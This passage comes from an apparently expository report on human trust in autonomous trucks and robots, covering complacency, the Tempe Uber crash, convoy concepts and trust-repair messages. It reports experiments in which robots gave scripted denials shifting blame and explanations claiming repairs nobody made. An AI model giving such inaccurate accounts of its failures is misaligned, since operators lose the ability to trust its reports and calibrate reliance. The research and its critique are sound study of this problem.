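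The crew also needs to respond differently to the two errors. After a needless stop, they have reason to doubt the truck's next stop, but not its steering. They can check the camera picture before anyone climbs down. After a miss, they have reason to doubt that a moving truck means a clear path. They should watch the road ahead, reduce the truck's speed or keep people off its route. Neither checking the camera after a stop nor watching the road addresses both errors, and a single trust rating can't show which correction a crew needs.

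Frequent false alarms can also lead a crew to override every stop. With the low threshold, 98 of the truck's 117 stops are needless, so a soldier who overrides them all will be right 84 per cent of the time but will also drive into all 19 obstacles that the truck had detected.

Misses are harder to notice than needless stops. Every needless stop interrupts the journey, but a truck can pass within a few centimetres of a post it failed to detect without the crew noticing. Until the truck hits something, the crew's trust may therefore reflect its false alarms quite well but hardly reflect its misses. Logs of what the sensors detected would help reveal misses, provided someone compares them with what was actually there.

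### Failing at something easy

People often judge a machine by how hard its task would be for them. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), a participant said a robot had failed the "much easier task" of getting around a stationary item, so it probably couldn't follow a moving object. A participant in the puzzle experiment similarly remarked that people rarely pick up air by mistake. In the Army's simulation, observers could compare the robot with soldiers who got everything right, which may have made its errors look worse.

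This reasoning usually works when applied to people. A driver who can't steer around a parked car is unlikely to manage a narrow mountain road. But a machine may do badly at tasks people find easy and well at tasks they find hard. The leader-follower trucks described earlier could hold a course more precisely than most people but were worse at judging overhanging branches. A soldier who sees such a truck stop for grass may conclude that it can't be trusted with anything harder, and so not use it where precise steering matters most, such as in a lane cleared of mines.

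The inference is sound when the hard task depends on the easy one. A truck that can't detect a parked car probably can't avoid a moving one, because both tasks require it to detect cars. The participant who doubted that the robot could follow a moving object may have been right for this reason. But a robot that stops for grass is weak at telling obstacles apart and may still steer well. Operators therefore have to consider which abilities two tasks share, and they can't judge that reliably by how hard the tasks would be for a person.

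### What people take to be the cause

People can attribute the same error to bad luck, a broken part or bad judgement. One participant in the puzzle experiment was willing to blame a failed grasp on a mechanical problem but would have been more annoyed by a software fault. Some people also saw a robot's errors as intentional. Participants who watched the arm put a pen in a mug sometimes described this as disobedience, and one person in the grocery experiment thought the robot was "purposely doing wrong". Earlier experiments reviewed by Violette and colleagues had mixed results on whether such distinctions affect trust much. In one, slips and mistakes reduced trust equally, and in another they differed only in their effect on how well-meaning the robot seemed.

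Mangalindan and colleagues found that a delivery robot was more likely to keep people's high trust after a failure if its message blamed something else. A crew that blames mud for a stuck truck may be right to keep trusting the truck on gravel, but if the real cause was a worn tyre, they will trust it too much on the next wet road.

Sometimes a vehicle seems to have made an error when it hasn't. Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) point out that people increasingly give robots a goal without specifying how to reach it, which can lead to unexpected behaviour. A truck that leaves its usual road to avoid a washed-out bridge may look lost to a crew that doesn't know the bridge is out.

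### When distrust spreads to other vehicles

A crew that has seen one truck fail must decide how much to trust the others. *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez et al., 2022) describes two possible reactions when a car's adaptive cruise control fails. Drivers with component-specific trust lose trust only in the cruise control, while drivers with system-wide trust also lose trust in the car's other automated functions.

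Experiments have found signs of system-wide trust. *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Make Predictions About Trust in Transportation Automation* (Winter, Rice and colleagues, 2016) summarises earlier simulations in which people worked with several devices at once. One unreliable device lowered their trust in the others, some of which could be perfectly reliable. In simulated building searches with unmanned ground vehicles, people adjusted their trust to each automated aid's reliability, but a poor aid still biased their view of a better one.

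Distrusting the whole group can be justified if one machine's fault affects the rest. In *Trust Aware Emergency Response for A Resilient Human-Swarm Cooperative System* (2020), a failed drone pulled its swarm 10 to 20 metres off target. Participants' trust in the swarm averaged 1.94 out of 5, compared with 3.83 when software limited the failed drone's influence and the swarm stayed within three metres of the target. The lower trust was reasonable because the healthy drones were also flying to the wrong place.

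A leader-follower convoy has a similar weakness, because a fault in the lead truck's sensors could mislead every follower, whereas a steering fault in one follower should affect only that truck unless it blocks the road.

When trucks drive independently, what an operator can infer about one truck from another's failure depends on whether they share the cause of that failure. Suppose trucks A and B run the same software, and mechanics have just checked B's sensors but not A's. There is a 10 per cent chance that the software is faulty, a 10 per cent chance that A has a broken sensor, and an 80 per cent chance of neither fault. For simplicity, assume the two faults can't occur together. Either fault makes an affected truck fail on half of its runs, while a sound truck fails on 5 per cent.

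| What the crew knows | Chance that A fails its next run | Chance that B fails its next run |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 14% | 10% |
| A has failed once, cause unknown | 37% | 21% |
| A has failed once and has a broken sensor | 50% | 5% |
| A has failed once and its sensors are sound | 30% | 30% |

While the cause is unknown, truck A's failure should lower the crew's trust in truck B, but by less than it lowers their trust in A. Inspecting A can be the best way to learn whether B is reliable. If mechanics find a broken sensor on A, the crew should trust B as much as any sound truck. If A's sensors are sound, the crew should trust B as little as A.

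Even a fault in shared software justifies distrust only under the conditions that trigger it. If the software mistakes grass for a solid object, every truck with the same version will probably stop for grass, but the fault shouldn't make them stop on bare gravel. An update may fix the trucks that have received it and leave the fault in the rest. Mud and satellite jamming can affect trucks with different software, so switching to another model may not help. Similarly, a hundred good runs by other trucks are evidence that the shared software works, but they don't rule out a cracked lens on the truck about to leave.

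## When do operators keep trusting a vehicle that makes errors?

People sometimes keep relying on a machine after watching it fail. They may also check it too little to notice its failures, or keep trusting it after its reliability has changed. A crew that overtrusts a faulty truck may run somebody over, which is a more serious risk than losing a good truck's help by giving up on it.

### Following a robot that has already failed

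In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) tested whether people would follow an unreliable robot in an emergency. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. Each of 42 volunteers, most of them college students, followed a robot to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. For some people, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled there twice. For several others, it stopped moving and an experimenter told them it had broken down.

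While each volunteer was in the conference room, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot lit up and pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. They could also have left through the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had seen it perform poorly minutes earlier. In a follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in.

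*Modeling the Human Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner et al., 2018) reports on 42 volunteers, 29 of whom had seen the robot fail. Of those 29, 27 followed it or stood beside it. In the same researchers' simulated emergency, only about half of the participants chose the robot again after a failure. The real experiment was small, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

The storyline doesn't explain the result either, because the researchers had already simulated a similar one. In the simulation, a robot took participants to a meeting room by a roundabout route and later offered to guide them out in an emergency. The roundabout route greatly reduced both their trust in the robot and their willingness to follow it.

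The simulated robot asked people whether they wanted its help. In the real building, the robot was already pointing when the door opened, and many people concentrated on it and didn't notice the exit sign. Wagner et al. acknowledge that these people may not have realised they had a choice, in which case following the robot was hardly a decision to trust it. The smoke and alarm may also have mattered, since people in emergencies tend to accept instructions. But some volunteers said they did not feel in immediate danger or that they took the risk to be part of the experiment. The real evacuation differed from the simulations in all these ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most.

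Afterwards, 81 per cent of the volunteers indicated that following the robot meant they trusted it, but Wagner et al. suspect that they were inferring their trust from what they had just done. A truck's crew might likewise report trusting the truck after a safe run simply because they had let it drive.

In *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* (2024), Wagner concludes that people tend to overtrust robots. That seems too general, since many people in the simulations refused to follow a robot that had failed. The conclusion also concerns evacuees rather than trained operators, though a convoy crew under fire might follow an autonomous truck's sudden turn just as readily if nobody had time to consider another route.

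### How good performance reduces checking

Operators may also miss errors because they have stopped looking for them. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) uses the term automation complacency for a decline in performance that occurs when a person doesn't monitor an automated system well enough. Manzey and colleagues' positive feedback loop explains how complacency can build up, as each correct result makes the next check seem less necessary. Research that the NTSB cites found that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare.

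Complacency can cancel out much of the benefit of better engineering. Suppose a truck makes a dangerous error on 50 of every 1,000 runs and its operator misses 10 per cent of them, which leads to five accidents. Engineers then reduce the errors to five per 1,000 runs. The operator, who now rarely sees an error, becomes complacent and misses 60 per cent of them, which leads to three accidents. Accidents fall by only 40 per cent even though the truck makes a tenth as many errors.

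An operator of the improved truck who expects the next run to go well will be right 995 times in 1,000. Their trust may be well calibrated, but they still watch too little, given how much harm the remaining errors can do. Telling them the exact error rate might not help, because watching for rare events is hard in itself. The NTSB concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures.

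### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving software. One operator sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road, keep her hands just above the steering wheel and take over in an emergency.

The operator had worked for Uber since June 2017, completed a three-week training course and received a reward for good performance. She had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. According to the video service's records, her phone was streaming a television show throughout the final trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on an earlier pass along the same stretch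 of road.

| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Approaches at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Keeps changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an emergency but holds back braking for one second, with no alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
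| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 mph | Begins to steer |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and it didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was moving into the car's path. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. The delay reduced that risk but left the operator as the main protection against a real collision.

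The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond in time to avoid hitting her. The car travelled nearly 100 metres in the five seconds that the operator was looking down.

About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same trip, the software alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control within three seconds. An operator can therefore respond quickly to a failure that triggers an alert and still miss one that doesn't. Her quick response may have made the car seem safe to leave unwatched, though nobody measured how much she trusted it. The NTSB treated her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of complacency, but she might have watched television during any monotonous job, and a single crash can't show how much of the distraction came from her experience with the car.

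That experience could not have justified looking away. Even if all 73 runs had been faultless, the car could still have had a dangerous failure rate as high as one run in 25. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, which is much stronger evidence about ordinary traffic. But Uber's operators said they only occasionally met people crossing outside crosswalks, so those runs tested the car's response to them far less often.

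Uber had removed other protections. Its software switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, its braking system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. Cameras in the cars recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video.

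The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. When testing resumed that December, Uber put two operators in each car again and kept Volvo's emergency braking active. It also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and installed a camera system that alerted operators who looked away from the road for several seconds.

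### Hands-free driving since Tempe

Ordinary motorists using Ford's BlueCruise must be similarly vigilant. The system steers and controls speed without the driver's hands on the wheel, but the driver must still watch for hazards (NTSB, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*). In March 2026, the NTSB held a public meeting on two fatal crashes that happened eight days apart in early 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia. In both, Fords using BlueCruise struck stationary vehicles at highway speeds. Neither the drivers nor the automation braked or tried to steer away, according to CNN (2026).

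According to findings quoted in Collision Repair Mag, the NTSB attributed the San Antonio driver's distraction, probably by the car's navigation system, to overreliance on the automation. It also found overreliance in Philadelphia, but that driver was drunk, speeding and probably using a phone. The Philadelphia crash is weaker evidence about trust, since a drunk driver may crash without any automation. The NTSB found that the driver of a car ahead of the Ford swerved around the stopped vehicles but then lost control and hit the roadside barriers.

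Ford's driver-monitoring system did not prevent either driver's inattention and missed some of their glances away from the road. A camera monitoring the operator of a supply truck could have the same weakness. These two investigations don't show how often drivers overtrust BlueCruise, because they don't cover trips where drivers paid attention or took over in time.

Cars that don't need a person supervising from the driver's seat avoid this problem. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. Per mile, the Waymo cars were in 68 per cent fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police, and they ran into the back of other vehicles 91 per cent less often. A very capable vehicle may therefore be safer with nobody at the wheel than a less capable one that depends on a person's attention. These results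 apply only to the Waymo cars studied, and an autonomous truck on a dirt track may be much less capable.

### Noticing that a robot has changed

Even operators who watch carefully may not notice that a machine has become less reliable. Furuya, Battistel and colleagues (2024), in *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes*, tested this with 20 students in virtual reality. The students watched a robot arm sort objects into two bins, one every four seconds. It sorted 25, 50 or 75 per cent of them correctly. Once a student felt that they understood how reliable the robot was, its reliability rose, fell or stayed the same. The student pressed a button when they noticed a change, pressed it again when they were confident about the new level, and then reported which of the three had happened.

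| Actual change in reliability | Correct reports |
|---|---|
| None | 36.1% |
| 25 percentage points | 47.9% |
| 50 percentage points | 66.7% |

When nothing had changed, students still reported a change on most trials. They were right little more often than the third of the time expected from guessing among the three answers. Although failures had the stronger effect on trust, students did not detect drops significantly faster than rises.

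The students typically felt confident after seeing only five to seven objects sorted. Furuya and colleagues compare them with someone who counts successes. A person who watched six attempts and reported a rise in reliability after four or more successes would have been right on 83 per cent of trials in which reliability rose from 50 to 75 per cent. The students were right on only half of these trials. However, the comparison makes the counting rule look better than it is, because the rule would also report a rise on 34 per cent of trials in which reliability had stayed at 50 per cent. Six observations are too few for anyone to judge such changes well, and the students' main mistake may have been to stop watching too soon. Those who watched for longer tended to be right more often.

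A truck's crew would usually have to detect smaller changes. Suppose a truck's reliability falls from 95 to 85 per cent, which triples its failure rate. It still has a 54 per cent chance of failing no more than once in the next ten runs, which would have been normal before the drop. At one run a day, the crew could easily go ten days without a clear sign of the change.

The students knew the robot might change, and they could see at once whether an object had gone into the right bin. Crews may be less alert to changes, and some failures look like normal work. In pilot tests for their simulated evacuations, Robinette and colleagues tried a robot that searched everywhere except where the exit was. Some people followed it for more than 15 minutes before realising it had failed. But a truck's crew can often see why the truck failed, whereas the students could not see why the robot arm did. If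 the truck had previously stopped only for grass, the crew could learn more from a single stop on bare gravel than the students learned from several wrong choices by the arm.

### Software updates and new terrain

A crew's experience with a truck comes from its past software and the roads it has already driven. A software update can make that experience misleading overnight, even though the truck looks the same from the cab. The update also may not make the truck uniformly better or worse.

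Suppose an update raises the truck's threshold for stopping, so that it makes far fewer needless stops but misses more obstacles, as in the earlier example. The crew would quickly notice the smoother ride but probably not the extra misses. They might therefore trust the truck more and watch the road less closely, even though the extra misses make their watching more important.

A software update can change a vehicle's behavior considerably, as Uber's did after the Tempe crash. The new software allowed for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and it kept an object's earlier positions even when it reclassified the object. It also braked to soften collisions it couldn't avoid, and Uber gradually removed the one-second delay before hard braking. An operator who knew only the old software might have trusted the new version too little around pedestrians and been unprepared for it to brake hard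 where the old version would have waited.

Long experience with a vehicle can make operators slower to adjust their trust when its reliability changes. In the Beta model, with the same illustrative starting totals and weights as before, an operator who has seen a truck complete 190 of 200 runs has a trust of 0.88. Suppose an update then lowers the truck's reliability to 70 per cent, and it completes 14 of the next 20 runs. The experienced operator's trust falls only to 0.83. A newcomer who has seen just those 20 runs has a trust of 0.52, much closer to the 0.48 that the model would eventually reach for a truck this unreliable. Real operators can adjust faster than the model if somebody tells them about the update and they give their old experience less weight.

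New terrain has a similar effect, but the crew is more likely to notice the change. RAND's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology May Improve Safety for U.S. Army Convoys* (2020) notes that developers had tested automated driving mainly on well-kept roads with standard markings and signs. A military convoy may have to cope with poor roads, open ground, herds of animals and combat. A crew can therefore learn little from thousands of good highway runs about how a truck will respond to animals on an unmarked track. Separate records for each software version and type of ground would show a crew how little of its experience applies to the next run.

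### The soldier in the follower truck

RAND, a US research organisation, compared three ways for the Army to use autonomous trucks in convoys. The table gives its estimates and its view of the technology in February 2020, nearly seven years ago.

| Concept | How it works | Fewer soldiers at risk | Readiness in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally manned | A soldier in the driver's seat of each follower truck monitors the system and the road | 28% | Ready to adapt for cities and highways |
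| Partially unmanned | Soldiers in a lead truck, with unmanned trucks following | 37% | Several years away for highway driving |
| Fully autonomous | All trucks unmanned | 78% | Technology did not yet exist |

RAND recommended the minimally manned convoy as a step towards the partially unmanned one. It mainly worried that a truck might stop at an obstacle it couldn't handle and expose the whole convoy to attack. A soldier aboard can take the wheel and get the truck moving again. The soldier doesn't need to pay constant attention, because he or she will notice when the truck stops, much as Uber's operator noticed when her car's software disengaged.

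The soldier must also catch errors that come without an alarm, such as the truck failing to detect a person on the road, which does require constant attention. The task resembles the one in Tempe, with hours of mostly uneventful driving and perhaps two or three seconds to act. If each truck previously carried two soldiers, the minimally manned convoy would also repeat Uber's decision to leave one operator alone. The threat of ambush might keep soldiers more alert than a test driver on a familiar city route, but it would also draw their eyes away from the truck's path to the roadside.

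RAND's percentages measure the reduction in soldiers exposed to danger, not the reduction in casualties. With 28 per cent fewer soldiers aboard, casualties among them would fall only if the risk to each remaining soldier rose by less than 39 per cent. For the partially unmanned convoy, the limit is 59 per cent. That risk comes from both attacks and crashes, so how much a monitor's lapses matter depends on how dangerous the route is. On a quiet road, where most of the danger comes from driving, an inattentive monitor could cancel much of the benefit. Neither limit accounts for people outside the trucks, whom a monitor's lapse also endangers.

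## Can an apology or explanation restore trust?

After an error, a vehicle can display or speak a message meant to restore the operator's trust. Researchers call this trust repair, and most of its methods come from how people repair trust with each other. Esterwood and Robert's *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI* (2022) describes four main kinds of message. The examples below are for a truck that has stopped for tall grass.

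| Message | Example | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "Sorry for the delay." | Expresses regret and admits fault, to improve the operator's view of the vehicle's intentions |
| Explanation | "The scanner registered grass as a solid object." | Gives the cause, so that the operator understands why the error happened |
| Promise | "I'll do better next time." | Raises the operator's expectations of the next run |
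| Denial | "I made no mistake. The map was wrong." | Shifts the blame, so that the operator doesn't hold the error against the vehicle |

Researchers often divide trustworthiness into ability (skill at the task), integrity (honesty and consistency) and benevolence (concern for the other person's interests). People may respond to a truck's messages as if it were concerned for them, even though it isn't. In *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) suggest that some messages may be better at restoring trust among people who believe robots can feel emotion.

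### A promise from an unmanned ground vehicle

Esterwood, Ali and colleagues, in *Promises and Trust Repair in UGVs* (2023), tested a promise made after an error much like the stop for grass. Twenty people sat in a driving simulator and monitored two unmanned ground vehicles while playing a game for bonus money. The vehicles requested a takeover when they met an obstacle, but each vehicle once stopped where there was no obstacle and didn't ask for help. Ten participants then received the message "I promise I'll ask for help when I need it next time", and the other ten received no message.

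At the end, the group that received the promise rated the vehicles' trustworthiness 0.59 points higher than the other group did, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Their ratings of benevolence were 1.37 points higher, but their ratings of ability were almost the same. The promise may have improved people's view of the vehicles' intentions without convincing them that the vehicles drove any better. That would be reasonable, since the message didn't explain the stop. The result needs repeating because each group had only ten people. Each vehicle also made only one such error, so neither broke its promise.

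Earlier vehicle studies mostly found that messages didn't restore trust. Esterwood and colleagues list three in which apologies and denials failed and one in which both succeeded. Explanations failed in two. Whether a denial works may depend on how clearly people can see what happened. Esterwood and Robert point out that a denial worked when participants heard a description of a driving error but not when they watched a video of one. A soldier standing in front of the grass is unlikely to believe that the truck made no mistake.

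Results for other robots are also mixed. Among the studies in Esterwood and Robert's review that gave a clear answer, apologies restored trust in three, failed to restore it in two and reduced it in one. Explanations restored it in one and failed in five. *AI Apology* (2024), a review of apologies by AI systems, reports similar disagreement over whether an explanation makes an apology more effective.

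### How messages changed the use of a delivery robot

The delivery experiment by Mangalindan and colleagues shows how messages affect what people do as well as what they report. Sixteen people each completed 60 simulated hospital deliveries, choosing whether to send a robot alone or drive it by remote control. The robot succeeded 75 per cent of the time when sent alone. After a failure, it gave one of four messages. A short explanation named a cause, such as mixed-up room numbers. A long explanation usually added a remedy, such as a staff member cleaning the camera lens. Another message combined an apology with a promise, and the last was a denial that attributed the failure to something else, such as wrong room information.

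The hidden Markov model introduced earlier, which infers trust from these choices, works as follows:

1. Before each delivery, a person has either high or low trust.
2. The state affects the person's choice. People with high trust sent the robot alone on all simple deliveries and 91 per cent of complex ones. With low trust, they did so on 51 and 46 per cent.
3. After the delivery, the person may move from one state to the other. The probability depends on whether they drove the robot themselves, whether it succeeded and which message they received.
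4. An algorithm finds the probabilities that best fit the choices people actually made.

| Event | Chance that high trust stays high | Chance that low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 100% | 21% |
| Failure, short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Failure, long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Failure, apology and promise | 67% | 4% |
| Failure, denial | 88% | 0% |
| Manual delivery | 14% | 0% |

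Long explanations were therefore best at repairing low trust, while denials were best at preventing the loss of high trust. According to these figures, a denial leaves more people with high trust than a long explanation does if more than about 42 per cent had high trust before the failure. Otherwise, the long explanation leaves more.

Even the best message repaired trust less often than a success did. People with low trust sent the robot alone only about half the time, so they had few chances to see it succeed. If simple and complex deliveries are equally common, the model implies that people with low trust would need about 13 deliveries on average to regain high trust through successes alone. A long explanation after every failure would reduce this to about 11.

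These estimates are rough. Sixteen people making 60 deliveries each would see at most about 240 failures in total, spread over four messages, and the researchers don't report margins of error for the probabilities. Every failure came with a message, so the experiment can't show whether any of the messages worked better than saying nothing.

### Apologies after one error and after several

Naderi and colleagues measured trust before and after an apology in their construction experiment. After each failure, the robot displayed a sad face, apologised aloud and asked for a second chance. The table gives participants' average trust out of 100.

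| Moment | Delivering materials | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| Before working with the robot | 65.3 | – |
| After a success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After a failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a pause for reflection | 65.2 | 61.0 |

Participants regained 44 per cent of the trust they had lost in the delivery task and 38 per cent in the counting task. Some of this recovery might have happened without the apology, but every participant received it, so there was no group to compare them with.

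In the delivery task, questionnaire ratings of the robot's warmth and communication returned to the high 70s. Ratings of its competence and consistency, which had fallen from the 70s to the low 50s, recovered only to the low 60s. As with the promise from the ground vehicles, people seem to have thought better of the robot's manner without becoming equally confident in its work. Some of the participants with the most negative attitudes to robots said that immediate action would be worth more than an apology on a noisy building site.

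Apologies also didn't keep people willing to use the robot after repeated errors. After one failure, 90 per cent would have given it another chance, but after two only 63 per cent would.

In a larger experiment by Esterwood and Robert, 240 people worked with a robot that made three errors and tried to repair trust after each. None of the four kinds of message fully restored its trustworthiness after the third error, according to Wadley, in *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes*. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, point out that the errors may have come too close together for trust to recover in between. The participants may also have been right not to regain full trust, because that would have meant ignoring the evidence of three errors.

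Promises are especially risky when an error is likely to happen again. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot's repeated failure reduced trust more if the robot had promised to improve after the earlier failure than if it had not responded. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) also warns against overcommitment. If a truck promises not to stop for grass but engineers haven't changed its software, it will probably stop again at the next patch.

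### When to give the message

The same message can have a different effect if it comes just before the operator's next decision. Robinette, Howard and Wagner tested this in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2015), using a simulated evacuation like the one described earlier. A robot led people to a meeting room, then a fire alarm sounded and they had 30 seconds to find an exit. When the robot had taken a direct route to the room, 71 per cent followed it to an exit, compared with 24 per cent when it had taken a roundabout route and gave no message.

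An apology or promise significantly increased this share when given during the emergency, but not when given on arrival at the meeting room. The evidence was clearer for the promise, since the difference between an early and a late apology could have been due to chance (p = 0.089). These results contradict Esterwood and Robert's review, which describes prompt messages as more effective.

Nayyar and Wagner (2018), in *When Should a Robot Apologize?*, repeated the experiment with similar results. After an early message, 23 per cent of participants followed the robot, compared with 70 per cent after a late one. Without the emergency, the figures were 42 and 50 per cent respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Late messages may therefore matter most when people have little time to think. When the late message stayed on screen for only three seconds, 53 per cent followed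 the robot.

Both experiments excluded people who couldn't identify the robot's message afterwards. In the second, this removed 234 of the 558 participants. A crew busy with radios and loading might miss the message just as often, and the results don't show how people who miss it would behave.

A message can also take time to affect trust. Webb and colleagues had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot that at one point refused to help immediately. The robot told half of them "I'm busy" and told the others, truthfully, that it had to help someone evacuate first. Trust fell sharply in both groups, from about 8 out of 10 to 4.26 without the explanation and 4.74 with it. By the end of the game, it had recovered to 6.21 without the explanation and 7.89 with it. A refusal differs from an error, and "I'm busy" may have lowered trust by sounding rude. Still, measuring trust only right after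 the refusal would have missed most of the explanation's benefit.

A truck crew's next decision about whether to let the truck drive itself may come the following morning. A reminder then that the route passes through tall grass would help them choose, whereas an apology might influence their choice just as much without improving it.

### An apology to soldiers

Soldiers may respond to apologies differently from civilians. Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022), in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, showed 64 civilians and 65 military personnel videos of house searches guided by a small drone. On the second floor, the drone reported no danger, but the viewer then met a thief or a smoking bomb that didn't explode. For half of each group, the drone named the faulty sensor and added, "I am sorry this put you in danger."

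Among civilians, trust rose by 0.80 points on a six-point scale after the apology, compared with 0.34 points without one. Among the military participants, trust also partly recovered, but the apology had no significant effect. Some of them said afterwards that a soldier might admit "I was wrong" but would rarely say "I am sorry". The researchers analysed the two groups separately, and a real effect can still produce a non-significant result, so these findings don't prove that the groups differ. They are still a reason to test a truck's messages on soldiers before using them in a convoy.

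The military participants might have responded better to the sensor explanation without the expression of regret, but the experiment didn't test the two parts separately.

### Restoring trust and calibrating it

A message can leave people worse off if it restores their trust in a robot that fails too often. In the delivery experiment, participants earned 50 points when a robot they had sent alone succeeded and lost 100 when it failed. At a 75 per cent success rate, sending it alone earned 12.5 points on average, whereas driving it themselves earned 30 every time. The robot would have had to succeed about 87 per cent of the time for sending it alone to earn as much as driving. Any message that encouraged people to send it alone therefore lowered their expected score, though it saved them the effort of driving.

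The long explanations also gave people false information. According to one, a staff member had cleaned the lens and so the error would not happen again, but the robots' success rate stayed at 75 per cent. Each delivery also involved a differently named robot, so a clean lens on one was little evidence about the next. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denials that shift blame from a robot that is at fault. The same objection applies to explanations that report repairs nobody has made.

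In the first evacuation experiment, the late message "This exit is closer" also persuaded people to follow the robot, although the other exit was about as close. Robinette and colleagues counted this as successful trust repair. It does not meet the standard in *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020), which is that an explanation should align trust with what a robot can do rather than simply increase it.

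Suppose the truck from the first example, which is 95 per cent reliable on gravel and 55 per cent reliable in mud, has just got stuck in mud. The table shows hypothetical trust levels and the resulting calibration gaps.

| Message after the failure | Trust on gravel | Gap on gravel | Trust in mud | Gap in mud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | −0.35 | 0.60 | +0.05 |
| "Sorry, I'll do better." | 0.75 | −0.20 | 0.75 | +0.20 |
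| "Wheels slipped in mud. Tyres unchanged. No fault found on gravel." | 0.90 | −0.05 | 0.60 | +0.05 |

The apology reduces undertrust on gravel but creates overtrust in mud. The third message raises trust only where it is warranted. It includes what failed, where the failure may recur and whether anyone has fixed it. If mechanics had fitted better tyres, the message should include that too, and higher trust in mud might be justified.

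A vehicle can't always supply this information. A truck that stops because it mistakes grass for a rock would probably display "rock ahead", since the same faulty perception produces both the stop and the explanation. A camera picture beside the message would let the operator see the mistake. For information tasks such as counting bricks, Naderi and colleagues recommend photographs, timestamps and confidence scores that workers can check. When the cause is unknown, the vehicle should display "cause unknown" rather than a plausible guess.

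An accurate explanation may also leave trust low for good reason. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) had people follow a human or robotic partner through a simulated military mission until they met a hazard. Some partners explained that they had failed to detect the hazard, which repaired participants' views of their ability, benevolence and integrity. Others explained that they had chosen the fastest route despite the risk, which repaired only participants' views of their ability. Participants responded similarly to humans and robots. If a truck takes a dangerous shortcut to save time, its crew should not fully trust it again unless somebody changes how it weighs speed against risk.

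Nor does accurate information always undo the effect of an error, as the Army squad-robot study found.

### Displaying confidence before an error

A vehicle can also help operators calibrate their trust by showing them how likely it is to succeed before a run. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested this with 155 people and a simulated ground vehicle. Participants had to get the vehicle across a partly hidden map and could switch between manual and autonomous driving. Debris knocked the vehicle off course in autonomous mode, and hitting a crater ended the task.

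To work out its confidence, the robot simulated each task 100 times. It compared how far its good results exceeded a minimum score with how far its bad results fell short of it. It then reported one of five confidence levels, from "very bad" to "very good". Some participants saw these reports, while others saw reports chosen at random. Everyone also completed some tasks without a report.

Participants lost the vehicle significantly less often with accurate reports than with none, although their reported trust did not rise significantly. They also abandoned more tasks, which accounts for some of the reduction in failures. Abandoning a task may have been reasonable, since participants lost three points for it and five for losing the vehicle. The result is close to what calibration should achieve, because participants did better without trusting the vehicle much more overall.

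Conlon and colleagues also propose a measure of reliance that would suit a truck:

control proportion = (robot's moves − operator's moves) / (robot's moves + operator's moves)

The value runs from −1, when the operator does all the driving, to +1, when the robot does. If the robot makes 45 of 60 moves, the value is +0.5. If the confidence reports are useful, the value should be higher on tasks where the robot reports high confidence than on tasks where it reports low confidence. A higher average alone would show only that people used the autonomy more.

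*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) found that similar reports helped supervisors of delivery robots complete more runs, though their trust rose only slightly. Drivers may benefit too. Kox and colleagues cite an automated-driving experiment in which people who could see the car's uncertainty spent more time on other tasks but took control faster when necessary.

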